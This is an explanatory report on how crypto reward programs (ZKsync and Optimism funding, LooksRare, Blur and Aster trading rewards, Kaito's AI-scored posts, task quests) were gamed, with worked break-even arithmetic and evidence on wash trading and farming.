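In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues found that secrecy can hurt the designer even when people guess the rule almost perfectly. In their model, a firm such as a bank accepts or rejects applicants, who all want to be accepted and will alter their records if doing so is easy enough. The firm chooses its rule expecting applicants to know it and respond this way. If the firm then keeps the rule secret, applicants estimate it from what happened to other people and alter their records to fit the estimate. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the firm's error rate the price of opacity.

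Suppose 100 applicants have true credit scores from 0 to 99, one at each score, and a bank wants to lend to those with 50 or more. Anyone can inflate their score by up to ten points, so the bank sets the cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone from 50 to 59 inflates their score to 60, nobody below 50 can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. If it hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 59, those from 50 to 58 inflate their scores only to 59, and the applicant already at 59 does nothing. The bank then rejects ten qualified applicants because they misjudged the cutoff by one point.

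The damage is large because people who game a rule do only as much as they think they must, so many end up just above where they believe the bar is. Hiding the rule can also help, making the price of opacity negative, because wrong guesses may cause unqualified applicants to fall short instead. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that a hidden rule most harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. In crypto, farmers are the well-connected group. They swap strategies in chat groups and buy research, while an ordinary user may know nobody else on the network.

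The same thing happened to a real account, Eddard's wallet. With an average balance about $10 higher, it would have passed the minimum and received 917 ZK. If the owner was a genuine user, secrecy cost them about $200 that they could have earned with a trivial change.

It doesn't follow that ZKsync should have published its rule in advance. The bank's bar still works when everybody knows it, because unqualified applicants can't afford to reach it. Any farmer could have afforded $40 per wallet. Publishing a rule is safe only if meeting it costs the wrong people more than it is worth to them, and ZKsync had no such rule. (Developers who keep their tests for AI models hidden face a similar choice.)

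### Optimism's judges

Optimism's Retro Funding program tries to avoid the problem by having people assess results. P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* gives the argument for it from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." Free software and educational material often help a whole network without earning their makers any money. A start-up's founders and investors accept years of losses because they may be able to sell the company later. Buterin wanted a fund that would pay public projects after they succeeded, so that people would have a similar reason to back good work early.

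Optimism reserved 859 million OP for retroactive funding, a fifth of its token supply and slightly more than it set aside for airdrops. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the payments in the first four rounds at more than $100 million. The voters, called badgeholders, were a small group chosen for their reputation. Each had one vote, however many tokens they owned, and had to follow a code of conduct with rules on conflicts of interest. Choosing the voters by hand protected the ballot against Sybil attacks.

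Optimism kept changing how voters turned their opinions into a budget. In the first round, a project's share depended on the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter gave it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded by the Optimism Foundation, shows how two voters could exploit this. If each has 100 tokens and spends them all on a different favourite project, each project gets a weight of √100 = 10. If they agree to give 50 tokens to each project, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A project gains weight when the same 100 tokens come from two voters instead of one, just as square-root formulas reward users for splitting activity between wallets.

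The second round paid in proportion to the total tokens each project received. This removed the gain from swapping votes, but a voter could still help a favourite most by giving it everything. The third round used the median of all votes above zero, so that a few extreme votes would matter less, but this meant a small vote could hurt a project. If five voters give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, the median is 30. If two rivals then give it one token each, the median drops to 20. An honest voter who thinks the project deserves a little also lowers the median, and would help the project more by leaving it blank. The fourth round kept a median but capped what any project could receive. A cap per project gives a large team a reason to enter its work as two projects, just as Arbitrum's cap per wallet gave farmers a reason to use several wallets.

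Briman and colleagues checked the rules against seven standard properties, such as whether more support can ever hurt a project and whether voters do best by voting honestly. The simple totals used in round two met five of the properties, the rule in round three met none, and the rule in round four met one. None of the four rules made honest voting the best strategy. Briman and colleagues recommend a method that adds artificial votes to the count so that the medians fit the budget. With this method, voters who care only about how close the result is to their ideal budget can't gain by misreporting that ideal.

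Both studies use proofs and simulated votes to show what voters could have done. They don't show that badgeholders actually colluded or sabotaged rivals. A more ordinary problem is that judging results takes a lot of work. The third round funded about 500 projects, and a voter who spent half an hour on each would have needed more than six full working weeks, so it was natural to rely on familiar names. Briman and colleagues assume that voters favour fields they know and think about how their choices will look to others. Past usefulness may be easier to agree on than future usefulness, but only among people who have had time to examine the projects. The third round also required a minimum number of voters per project, and a project that fell short got nothing, however good it was. This gave teams just below the minimum a strong reason to campaign for votes.

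### From votes to metrics, and then a pause

Optimism's solution was to let voters choose the measures and use software to do the scoring. In the program's seventh season, in 2025, citizens voted on evaluation algorithms instead of projects, as cerv1.eth explained to them in *Retro Funding S7*. One funding stream, Onchain Builders, rewarded applications for usage, growth in deposits and support for moving between related networks. The other, described in Optimism's *Retro Funding* proposal, rewarded compilers, debuggers and similar tools for building applications.

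This saves the voters much work and treats unknown teams the same as famous ones. It also brings back the weakness of a formula. ZKsync's records show how easily one of these measures can move. In late November 2023 a single depositor put about $40 million into one application on Era, then withdrew it in early January. A program that measured growth in deposits that December would have recorded a great success. The depositor met none of ZK Nation's seven criteria and so got nothing, but a metric for judging applications would need some other way to discount such a deposit.

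There is little evidence on whether the metrics picked better projects, because the program stopped soon afterwards. Voters approved up to 1.35 million OP for another round of Onchain Builders in July 2025, under Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025). But according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), no new round began after the seventh season. In January 2026, the foundation announced in Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) that it was pausing Retro Funding for at least 12 months. It said it now needed to concentrate on its own software and business customers, and that coordinating many separate teams had proved inefficient.

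By August 2026 Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP through the program, 9.5 percent of the reserve, and it forecast no new payments before May 2027. It said it paused partly to evaluate the money already committed. Optimism changed its strategy before anyone had established whether the funded projects would have done the same work without the money, so the pause doesn't prove that judging past results fails.

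### Working for a reward nobody has promised

Secrecy about rewards hurts some people more than others. Someone who used ZKsync because it was cheap and convenient had already got what they paid for. Missing the airdrop was disappointing and perhaps unfair, but they lost nothing they were relying on. A developer who spends months on free software because a fund may reward it later is in a much weaker position, since the fund may change its mind after the work is done.

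Suppose the work costs a developer $10,000 and would earn $30,000 if the program judged it useful. With a 50 percent chance of payment, it would earn $15,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If doubts about the program's future cut that chance to 25 percent, the average drops to $7,500 and a developer who needs the money should stop. Uncertainty about whether there will be another round is enough to cause this, even if the designer treats everyone fairly.

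In a forum thread on Optimism's *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions*, one developer wrote in January 2026 that they had been trying since November to submit a project for a grant. They said nobody had answered their letters and forms, and the project still had the status "Enrolled in Retro Funding". They wondered whether a glitch in the algorithms was to blame. Another participant told them that the program had closed.

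Vague or shifting criteria can drive out honest contributors before farmers, because a developer usually has one project while farmers have many. In the discussion of Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026), the governance firm GFX Labs complained about a separate 12 million OP grants program in 2024. It said the foundation had kept changing who was eligible while applications were under way. GFX Labs asked for either narrow, stable goals or full independence for the council that awarded the grants, but it still supported the pause in Retro Funding.

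Discretion also lets designers reward whomever they like. ZKsync gave 2.8 percent of its airdrop to outside groups, including holders of the Pudgy Penguins and Milady collectibles, who did not need to have used the network. ZK Nation said these groups shared its values and would make good long-term members. It set the awards for applications partly by their "loyalty to the ZKsync ecosystem" and their potential for growth. These may be sensible qualities to reward, and some would be hard for a farmer to fake. But a user who had met all seven criteria and received nothing could not check whether ZK Nation had judged those qualities well.

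Optimism's reserve depends on the same kind of trust, because Buterin's plan works only if early backers believe the money will still be there when the work succeeds. In January 2026 the foundation said it would propose putting some or all of the roughly 775 million OP left in the reserve to other uses, subject to a vote.

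## LooksRare, Blur and Aster: rewards for trading activity

Optimism's metrics were meant to measure how much an application had grown. Exchanges that hand out tokens have often used a simpler measure, trading volume, which is the value of the trades each customer makes. High volume attracts traders, who want to be able to buy and sell quickly, but it is easy to fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or a partner, which creates volume without any real change of ownership. They usually do this to mislead others about demand, but when an exchange pays for volume, they can profit from the rewards even if nobody is misled.

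In 2022, LooksRare rewarded users for their volume of trades in NFTs, or digital collectibles. Blur, which opened later that year, mainly rewarded offers to buy and sell them. In 2025, Aster, an exchange for betting on crypto prices, also rewarded volume, but combined it with other measures and kept the weight of each measure secret.

### LooksRare's first days

LooksRare launched on 10 January 2022 as a rival to OpenSea, then by far the largest NFT marketplace. Each day it divided a set number of its LOOKS tokens among traders according to their share of that day's volume. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) found that NFT wash trading on Ethereum peaked the day after the launch. Meebits was the collection with the most wash trades that day, and nearly 93 percent of its transactions took place on LooksRare.

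In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) examined Ethereum's records up to 18 January. For each NFT, they drew a graph with an arrow from every seller to every buyer, then looked for loops that brought the NFT back to an earlier owner. They removed loops that ran through exchanges or other automated services, and those in which nobody paid anything. They generally counted a remaining loop as wash trading only if there was further evidence that the accounts had worked together, such as one account funding the others or collecting their money afterwards, or the group's balance coming to zero apart from gas fees.

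By this test, wash trades made up 85 percent of LooksRare's $3.9 billion volume, compared with 0.5 percent of OpenSea's. The average sale was about $240,000 on LooksRare and about $2,000 on OpenSea.

Later estimates for LooksRare are higher. *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2* (Alsie L., 2023) used four simple rules to flag suspicious trades and estimated that they made up 98 percent of volume. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also searched for loops and put wash trading at 94.5 percent of volume over 2022 and 2023. But only 22 percent of the LooksRare trades it examined were wash trades. These averaged 112 ETH each, while the rest averaged less than 2 ETH. Most trades on LooksRare were therefore probably genuine, but the exchange based its rewards on the value traded.

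La Morgia and colleagues describe a pair of accounts that sold the same NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour, producing 5,734 ETH of volume, or about $19.3 million. The accounts paid roughly $388,000 in fees and gas and collected LOOKS worth $1.49 million, for a profit of $1.1 million.

Of the 457 wash-trading operations on LooksRare that claimed rewards, 365 made money. Wash traders on other marketplaces who hoped to sell an NFT at an inflated price took a much bigger risk. About 65 percent of their operations had not led to a sale to an outsider, and only half of the rest made a profit after fees.

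La Morgia and colleagues estimated the total profit on LooksRare at about $417 million, which is probably too high. They credited each operation with all the tokens its accounts collected in their next claim, so if an account traded several NFTs before claiming, they may have counted the same tokens several times. Their estimate is 12.6 percent of LooksRare's wash volume, more than twice the rate of profit in the example above.

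### The wash trader's break-even

Suppose an exchange gives out tokens worth *R* dollars a day in proportion to volume, and every dollar of trading costs a fraction *f* in fees. If the day's total volume is *V*, someone who contributes a small amount *v* of it earns *vR*/*V* and pays *fv*. Their profit is

*v* × (*R*/*V* − *f*).

Wash trading is profitable as long as *V* is below *R*/*f*, so wash traders keep adding volume until the total approaches that figure. Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is $10 million and *f* is 2 percent. When volume is $200 million, each dollar traded earns five cents and costs two. At $500 million, each dollar earns only the two cents it costs, so traders have no reason to add more.

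The pair of accounts on LooksRare earned 7.7 percent of their volume in rewards and paid 2 percent in costs. At that token price, the day's volume could have been almost four times as high before such trades became unprofitable. One likely reason it stayed lower is that few people could afford to compete. The pair's first sale was for 930 ETH, so the buying account needed more than $3 million to begin, even though most of that money went straight to its partner.

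A large wash trader also has a reason to stop early, because extra volume dilutes the reward on the volume they already have. If *n* equally large wash traders produce nearly all the volume and each chooses the most profitable amount, the total volume is (1 − 1/*n*) × *R*/*f*. With the same illustrative figures, two traders would stop at a combined $250 million and each make $2.5 million a day. Ten would stop at a combined $450 million and each make $100,000 a day.

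Traders also have to decide how much to trade before they know the day's total volume. La Morgia and colleagues suggest that some operations lost money because the exchange was unexpectedly busy, and others because the price of LOOKS fell before the traders claimed their rewards.

LooksRare responded by raising fees and limiting daily rewards, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found that many people went on wash trading. The formula explains why. Neither change makes wash trading unprofitable at every volume. They only lower the volume at which it stops paying, as these illustrative cases show for an exchange with $10 million of organic trading a day:

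| Daily rewards | Cost of trading | Break-even volume | Share that is wash trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | $500 million | 98% |
| $10 million | 4% | $250 million | 96% |
| $1 million | 2% | $50 million | 80% |

Doubling the fee halves the volume but hardly changes the share that is fake. Even cutting rewards by 90 percent leaves four fifths of the volume fake. This fits Niu and colleagues' finding that the wash-trading share fell from 98.2 percent in January 2022 to 69.5 percent a year later, as LooksRare reduced its rewards in stages. Changes in the token's price and in organic trading will also have affected the share.

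If the exchange's own fee is the only cost of trading, then at the break-even point it collects *fV* in fees, which equals the *R* it gives away, and the wash traders have in effect bought its tokens at the market price. Organic traders get their fees back in full, but the exchange could have done the same for them by charging no fee. Before break-even, the exchange gives away more than it collects. LooksRare gave the pair of accounts $1.49 million in tokens and received about $387,000 in fees.

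### What a shared pool buys

LooksRare uses a shared reward pool like the one Halaburda and colleagues model, where each dollar of volume is a claim and *f* is the cost of producing it. If a claim in such a pool costs $5 to produce, a $1 million pool attracts claims until there are 200,000 of them, when each earns $5. A fixed payment of more than $5 per claim would attract claims without limit.

Combining a fixed pool with a fixed payment per claim can be expensive. With a pool Ω, a cost per claim *c* and a payment *r* below *c*, the number of claims rises from Ω/*c* to Ω/(*c* − *r*). If each claim costs farmers $5 to produce, a $4 payment alone attracts none of them, but adding it to a $1 million pool attracts a million claims and brings the total bill to $5 million. A pool alone keeps the bill at $1 million even if the designer has misjudged the farmers' costs. If farmers automate the work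 and produce claims for 50 cents each, they submit two million claims and the bill stays the same.

A shared pool limits what the designer can lose, but it doesn't guarantee anything useful in return, because that depends on what people have to do to earn a share. LooksRare's pool capped its spending on rewards, but most of the trading volume it paid for was worthless.

Halaburda and colleagues argue for tolerating farmers who do useful work, because they see the reward program as a way for the platform to buy something from whoever supplies it most cheaply. In one of their examples, a platform charges for access and suits some people better than others. With no extra activity, its best price is 0.60, and 60 percent of potential users join. Farmers can supply a useful input, such as deposits that make trading easier, for 0.20 a unit. Verified users would want 0.80, which is more than the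 input is worth to the platform.

If the platform excludes farmers, it buys nothing. If it lets them in, it buys 1.79 units, and the value of the service to its best-suited user rises from 1.2 to 2.2. The platform then doubles its price to 1.20, and everyone still joins because the service has improved by more than the price increase. Its profit rises from 0.36 to 0.84. The farmers receive all the rewards but only break even, and every organic user except the one the service suits least is strictly better off than if the platform had excluded farmers.

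The argument fails for wash trades because fake volume does not improve the service, so users gain nothing and the platform has no improvement to charge for. The volume is therefore not worth buying, even cheaply from farmers. It may also mislead people who take volume as a sign of demand, although *Market Manipulation in NFT Markets* (Oh, 2023) found that more than $422 million of NFT wash trades had a negligible effect on market outcomes.

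Much activity falls between deposits and wash trades in usefulness. Farmers might write product reviews that are worth something, but less than a real customer's. For such cases, Halaburda and colleagues recommend excluding only claims that contribute less than they cost, counting any harm they do. This is sensible, but it requires the platform to estimate what each claim contributes. In the model, the platform pays for the useful activity itself, whereas a real exchange pays for a record of it. Wash trading was a problem because exchanges could not easily tell which records represented something useful.

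Paying in tokens gives recipients a stake in the platform's success, but that may not be enough to get them to contribute. *Airdrop Games* (Georganas, Kiayias and Penna, 2025) studies a project that gives tokens to potential contributors in advance and whose token price depends on how many then contribute. In one example, ten people each receive a token that will be worth $10 if at least five of them do $1 of work each, and nothing otherwise. If exactly five are working, none of them wants to stop, because the token would become worthless. But if nobody is working, nobody wants to start, because one person's work isn't enough to give the token any value.

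A stake motivates people in this example because each person can make a large difference, which is usually not possible in a big airdrop. If 10,000 people equally share 10 percent of a project's tokens, someone whose work raises the project's value by $1,000 gains one cent from it. LooksRare's wash traders had even less reason to care about the project's value, since they could sell their LOOKS as soon as they claimed them.

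### Blur's standing bids

Blur opened to the public in October 2022 and promised three airdrops, which Alsie L. describes. None rewarded trades on Blur itself. One was for people who had traded NFTs on Ethereum in the six months before the launch, excluding wash trades. Another was for listing NFTs for sale on Blur, and the third was for bidding on them.

A bid on Blur is an offer to buy that stays open until someone accepts it or the bidder withdraws it. According to Blockworks' *NFT Marketplace for ‘Pro Traders’ Could Unseat OpenSea*, bids earned points even if nobody accepted them. *Point Systems*, a company blog post, explains that a bid earned more the longer it stayed open and the closer it was to the floor price, the lowest asking price for any NFT in the collection.

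This last condition made Blur's rule much better than LooksRare's. Suppose a farmer keeps a $100,000 bid open, there is a 5 percent chance each day that someone accepts it, and reselling the NFT would lose 4 percent. Leaving aside interest on the money, the bid costs $200 a day on average, or 0.2 percent of its size. By the same reasoning as before, rewards of $1 million a day would support $500 million of such bids. (These figures are again only illustrative.)

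Blur paid more for bids near the floor price, so farmers earned most by making offers that sellers might want. If it had paid the same for every bid, farmers would have bid too low for anyone to accept. Such bids would have been useless to sellers, and because they cost almost nothing, farmers could have made almost any number of them.

Farmers' bids were useful to sellers, though the farmers may have cared only about points. NFTs are hard to sell quickly because each is unique and few people may be looking for one. Crypto Valley Journal reported that farmers were bidding millions of dollars at the floor price of the largest collections, so owners could sell at once instead of waiting for a buyer. One person sold 71 Bored Ape Yacht Club NFTs to these bidders.

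Blur's bids, like deposits, are therefore something useful that farmers can supply, though with some reservations. Farmers concentrated their bids in the biggest collections, where owners probably had the least trouble selling already. They could also withdraw their bids when prices began to fall, which is when sellers would need them most. The bids help only while they are in place, and Blur had to keep paying for them.

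Some of Blur's other rewards were less useful to its customers. For its second season, it gave the highest loyalty scores to people who listed their NFTs only on Blur, according to Blockworks' *Blur Pushes Second Crypto Airdrop To Keep NFT Traders Off OpenSea*. This took business from rivals but meant that fewer buyers saw each NFT. Listings are also easier to fake than bids near the floor price, because someone who asks an absurdly high price runs no risk of selling. Blur asked users not to do this, which suggests that its formula did not fully prevent it.

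Estimates of wash trading on Blur vary far more than those for LooksRare. On 10 February 2023, four days before Blur launched its token, Alsie L. reported that trades flagged as wash trading made up only 11 percent of Blur's volume and 1.56 percent of its trades. The share of trades was similar to that on marketplaces that offered no rewards. Alsie L. also noted that people had kept listing NFTs after Blur stopped rewarding them for it, and concluded that Blur's volume was mostly genuine.

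After Blur distributed its token and opened a new season of rewards, the data company CryptoSlam detected at least $577 million of wash trades linked to Blur, according to Forkast's *At least US$577 million Blur-linked NFT sales wash trades, CryptoSlam says*. Forkast later reported that, by CryptoSlam's figures, wash trades made up more than 85 percent of all NFT sales volume on Ethereum on 20 February and 66 percent in March. But the data site CoinGecko found only $150 million of wash trades on Blur in all of February, according to The Block's *Why NFT wash trading was up 126% in February*.

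The periods don't match exactly, but the definition of a wash trade probably explains much of the difference. CryptoSlam looked for NFTs resold quickly at nearly the same price. Farmers who bid for points will produce many such sales without trading with themselves. When an owner accepts a farmer's bid, the farmer has an unwanted NFT and can sell it by accepting another farmer's bid. Each sale is between different people and passes a real risk to the buyer, but the record looks much like wash trading. Alsie L. acknowledges a similar weakness in the Dune filter, which sometimes flags professional traders who buy back the same NFT.

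Niu and colleagues estimate that wash trading made up 29.9 percent of Blur's volume. They compare marketplaces that offered rewards with those that did not, and count Blur among those that did not, which is correct only if "rewards" means payments for trades. Their figure for OpenSea, 25.1 percent, can't serve as a baseline either, because it depends on an implausible total volume of 37 billion ETH, which would be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

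### Aster's unverifiable volume

Aster is an exchange for perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price with borrowed money. Its backers include the family office of Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao. In September 2025, Aster redesigned its points program ahead of a second airdrop. Traders rushed in, and within a day Aster had overtaken its main rival, Hyperliquid, with $13.5 billion in trading volume, according to DL News' *Aster overtakes Hyperliquid with $13bn volume as exchange teases second airdrop*.

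Aster offered 4 percent of the token supply for Stage 2, according to *Trade Smarter & Earn Better* (2025). Traders earned points for trading volume, how long they held positions, using Aster's own assets as collateral, and both profits and losses. There were also bonuses for teams and referrals. Aster didn't disclose the weights and reserved the right to disqualify wash trades.

Aster may have meant its points for losses to reward real risk, since a person who trades only with themselves makes no overall profit or loss. But a trader can bet equal amounts on a price rising and falling, so that one bet gains what the other loses. If the program scores the two bets separately, the trader earns points for both without taking any risk.

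In Stage 3, Aster changed the rule to count only the net profit or loss for each hour. It then had to warn traders not to close one of two opposite positions just before the hour and the other just after, which would put the profit and the loss in different hours. It also said it adjusted "farmed points", so the score a trader saw might not match their final award.

Stage 3 based trading points partly on the fees people paid instead of on their volume alone. If everyone pays the same rate, a trader's share of the fees equals their share of the volume, and the break-even point stays at *R*/*f*. Basing points on fees therefore removes only the advantage of traders who get a discount.

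Aster's low fees made very high volumes possible with modest rewards. A Dune snapshot shows $48.18 billion of trading in 24 hours and $16.6 million in fees, or about 0.034 percent of volume. At that rate, $1 million of rewards could cover the fees on about $2.9 billion of wash trading. If traders valued the day's points at $16.6 million or more, the points could have covered the fees on the day's entire volume, even if it was all wash trading.

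In the same snapshot, open interest (the value of contracts that traders had not yet closed) was about $256 million, so daily volume was 188 times open interest. Wash trading would produce a high ratio like this because it creates volume without leaving positions open, but so would genuine traders who close their positions the same day.

On 5 October, DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto exchanges, stopped listing Aster's volume. The Block's *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns* (2025) reported that DefiLlama had found that Aster's volume closely mirrored Binance's. CoinDesk's *XRP Volumes on Aster DEX Mimic Those on Binance* described the match as one-to-one, while Hyperliquid's correlation with Binance was 0.59. Some correlation could arise because all exchanges get busier when prices move, and because firms that trade on two exchanges to profit from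 price gaps create matching volume on both. But a nearly perfect correlation is suspicious. However, one model of wash-trading risk rated Aster "low" and Hyperliquid "medium".

Aster did not publish who placed and filled each order, which is the information the studies of LooksRare depended on. Outsiders therefore could not determine whether Aster's volume was genuine, and there is no estimate of its wash-trading share comparable to those for LooksRare and Blur. In DL News' *Aster’s $100bn perp volume was ‘suspicious’. But was it fake?*, 0xngmi, the pseudonymous head of DL News' sister company DefiLlama, said it went too far to call the volume totally fake: "We don’t really have any data to back it up."

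DefiLlama restored Aster's figures about two weeks later, with gaps in the record (Okoth, 2025, *DefiLlama Relists Aster Perpetual Data With Verification Gaps and Caution Warnings*). It did so at Aster's request while working on better measures. DefiLlama's founder, 0xngmi, said in Unchained's *DeFiLlama Founder Calls Aster Still a Black Box After Relisting Data*, "It’s still a black box and we can’t verify the numbers."

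A decentralised exchange for perpetual futures can be open to inspection. On Hyperliquid, anyone can follow all orders, cancellations and trades, as *Public Trader Identity* (2026) describes. Hyperliquid handled an average of $6.6 billion a day in July 2026, 36.8 percent of trading on such exchanges.

Aster had been releasing nearly 80 million new tokens a month. In March 2026 it switched to releasing them only as rewards for staking, which means locking tokens up for a period, and it expected this to cut releases by 97 percent (The Block, *Aster perps DEX switches to staking-only token emission model*, 2026). According to Blockworks (2026), these rewards come to 450,000 ASTER a week, and holders can lock their tokens for up to four years.

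Staking is harder to fake than trading volume, because a wash trader can send the same money through an exchange many times in an hour but cannot lock up the same token twice at once. However, rewards for staking do not reward trading, since a person can stake for four years without making a trade. Staking also does not make Aster's trading figures easier to check. Blockworks notes that Aster's new blockchain does not yet let outsiders help validate transactions and that its core code is not public.

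## Kaito: paying for social media posts scored by software

Aster's traders paid a fee on every trade, but posting on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, is free. For 13 months, a company called Kaito gave people points for posting about crypto there. Kaito sold a search engine for crypto news, and OAK Research's *Kaito (KAITO)* gives its price as $833 a month. Kaito's points program, Yaps, used AI to score the posts, and Kaito and other projects gave out tokens based on the scores. In January 2026, X cut the program off, blaming it and similar apps for a flood of spam.

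### What Kaito claimed to measure

Kaito launched Yaps on 11 December 2024, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm. Coinone's *카이토(KAITO)* (2025), a Korean exchange's guide based on Kaito's documents, gives the reasoning behind it. Advertisers want to pay for attention, but bots can easily inflate likes and views. Kaito said it would measure three other things:

- "Proof-of-work", the amount of relevant content an account produced.
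- "Proof-of-exchange", real interactions with other people, weighted by their reputation.
- "Proof-of-insight", or how insightful, original and focused the discussion was.

The last of these required software that could evaluate writing. Lumiterra, a project that ran a Kaito campaign, told users with no points that Kaito's "LLM-based evaluation system" might not have rated their posts as insightful or original enough. (An LLM, or large language model, is AI that writes and interprets text.) A post could also earn nothing if too few reputable accounts responded to it. BeInCrypto complained that Kaito's white paper did not clearly explain how the rewards would produce thoughtful discussion.

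The scores were worth money. Kaito allocated 10 percent of its own token to early users and partners and another 7.5 percent to later rewards for people who posted, according to Coinone. Other projects paid for leaderboards about themselves. Lombard, for example, set aside 1.6 million BARD tokens for Kaito's users, according to its *Kaito Yappers*. Users could also vote with their Yaps on which projects got a leaderboard. BitPinas' *Crypto’s New Money Printer?* repeats one user's account of projects offering up to $2 per Yap for these votes.

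### The rules tighten

Users began testing the score immediately. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* reported claims that repeating the word "reply" in a post had earned hundreds of Yaps. Blockworks asked Kaito about this but had not received an answer when it published.

By June 2025, the complaints were about the volume of posts. *Kaito Adjusts Crypto Mindshare Algorithm After Backlash* (Okoth, 2025) reports that one critic described a person who posted more than 900 replies in a day and only wanted "to dump tokens on day one". Kaito limited how many posts would count each week and excluded those that discussed only rewards or rankings. The weekly limit made it pointless to post all day from one account, but, like Arbitrum's cap per wallet, it also gave people a reason to open a second account.

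On 8 August Kaito stopped counting replies towards its rankings. It blamed "reply-guy circles", groups of users who answered one another to raise their scores. It also tightened its reputation requirements and added filters for new accounts, bought followers and paid engagement. blocmates' *"KaitoFail?" New Rules Ignite War Between Big and Small Creator Accounts* (2025) quotes a user who called the change "a disaster for small accounts", because newcomers relied on replies to get noticed. Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, acknowledged that the new rules might shut out good new writers.

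### Complaints and counts

Much of the case against Yaps rests on anecdotes. In August 2025 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT accused one of Kaito's partners of inflating its user numbers, but BeInCrypto's *ZachXBT Accuses Kaito of Heavily Inflating User Metrics* noted that he gave no proof. In December he published location data for more than 70,000 accounts on Kaito and similar apps, only 26 percent of which were in developed countries. Location data can't show whether the account holders wrote their own posts or cared about the projects.

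The largest number came from Ki Young Ju, founder of the data firm CryptoQuant. On 10 January 2026 he posted that bots had generated 7,754,367 posts about "crypto" the previous day, up 1,224 percent, according to Live Bitcoin News. The increase implies a baseline of about 586,000 posts. Ju did not explain in the post how he had told bots from people, and he did not mention Kaito. Yaps had been running for more than a year by then, so it can't by itself explain a sudden thirteenfold jump.

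CommunityOne's *The Reality of Crypto Kaito and the Future of Infofi*, published the day before the ban, comes closest to measuring gaming. CommunityOne reviewed by hand hundreds of posts from campaigns by three young exchanges. On almost all the active leaderboards it examined, 30 to 80 percent of the top 20 accounts belonged to "mercenary" creators, who promoted many projects for pay. These creators made about 12 posts a month for a campaign, while ordinary community members made only one more post than they would have made anyway.

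These figures need some caution because CommunityOne offers crypto projects a different way to build a following, and its own reviewers decided who was a mercenary. The figures are also less damning than they first appear. On one board, mercenaries held 16 of the top 20 places, but fans of the exchange took the first two. Kaito's score could apparently identify enthusiasts, though paying them did little to make them post more.

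None of these figures measures how many of the rewarded posts were written by a language model. X and many others complained about machine-written spam, but nobody quoted in the coverage gave a count.

### The ban and its aftermath

Tiger Research's *What If* includes Hu's account of the last three days. On 13 January 2026, X emailed Kaito about a possible review. X sent a formal legal notice the next day, and Kaito replied the same day. On 15 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting. Hu said Kaito learned of the decision from Bier's public post.

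The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reported that Bier blamed these apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". X had already revoked their access to its API, which outside software uses to read posts. Bier expected things to improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore".

Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day. Hu wrote that the company had spent a year trying stricter eligibility, higher thresholds, filters and different incentives, but that "issues of low quality and spam largely remained". He partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival apps with looser rules. Squiffs, in *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards*, quotes his conclusion that "a fully permissionless distribution system is no longer viable", meaning one that anyone can join. Kaito's replacement, Kaito Studio, would let brands choose creators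 who met set criteria and agree on the work with them in advance. A rival, Cookie DAO, also closed its program and had to decide what to do about campaigns that projects had already paid for.

By April, Kaito was also working with the betting site Polymarket on markets where people bet on how much attention a topic will get, according to the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz (2026). This ends direct payment for posts, but someone who has bet that a project will get more attention still has a reason to post about it.

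Machine-written replies continued on X after the ban. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically (Fernandez, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*). Bier said most of them were posting about AI to build a following and attract paid promotion from AI companies, so they had a financial motive even without Kaito.

X had also been paying for engagement through its Creator Revenue Sharing program. In September 2026 it sued two users in London, alleging that they had run a network of Bitcoin accounts to collect at least £207,384. X claims that the accounts posted near-identical text, in one case 11 seconds apart, and replied to one another with comments such as "Massive" and "Bullish" (Torpey, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000*). No court has tested these allegations. Before it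 sued, X had replaced the program with one that counts only certain views by paying subscribers, which should make fake audiences more expensive.

### Paying for small tasks

Kaito had to judge quality, which is difficult. Many crypto projects instead pay for "quests", small tasks that software can check exactly, such as sending a token or trying out an application. *Quest Love* (Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) examines one such program, run by a company that chose to remain anonymous. During 2024, 1.2 million wallets completed its quests about 80 million times, an average of roughly 67 each.

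Most tasks earned users only points, which they could hope would count towards an airdrop. When the company announced that it had already taken the snapshot, completions fell by 29.5 percent at once and by 61.7 percent within two weeks. Soon after the airdrop began, they were down 93.5 percent.

The company later added ten cents' worth of tokens to the reward for some tasks, for a week at a time. Completions of one task rose from the usual 3,500 or so to 44,196 that week, then fell back to their old level. Completions of another task, which cost more than ten cents to complete, did not increase.

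The researchers also persuaded the company to require a minimum balance for some tasks. Users kept this money, but a farmer with 1,000 wallets might need $10,000 where an ordinary user needed $10. Completions of one task fell 91 percent, from 268,104 to 23,923, when the company introduced a $10 minimum. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because completions across the program fell by 45.7 percent at about the same time. If this task had followed the overall trend, it would have had about 146,000 completions, so the minimum seems to have removed around 84 percent of those.

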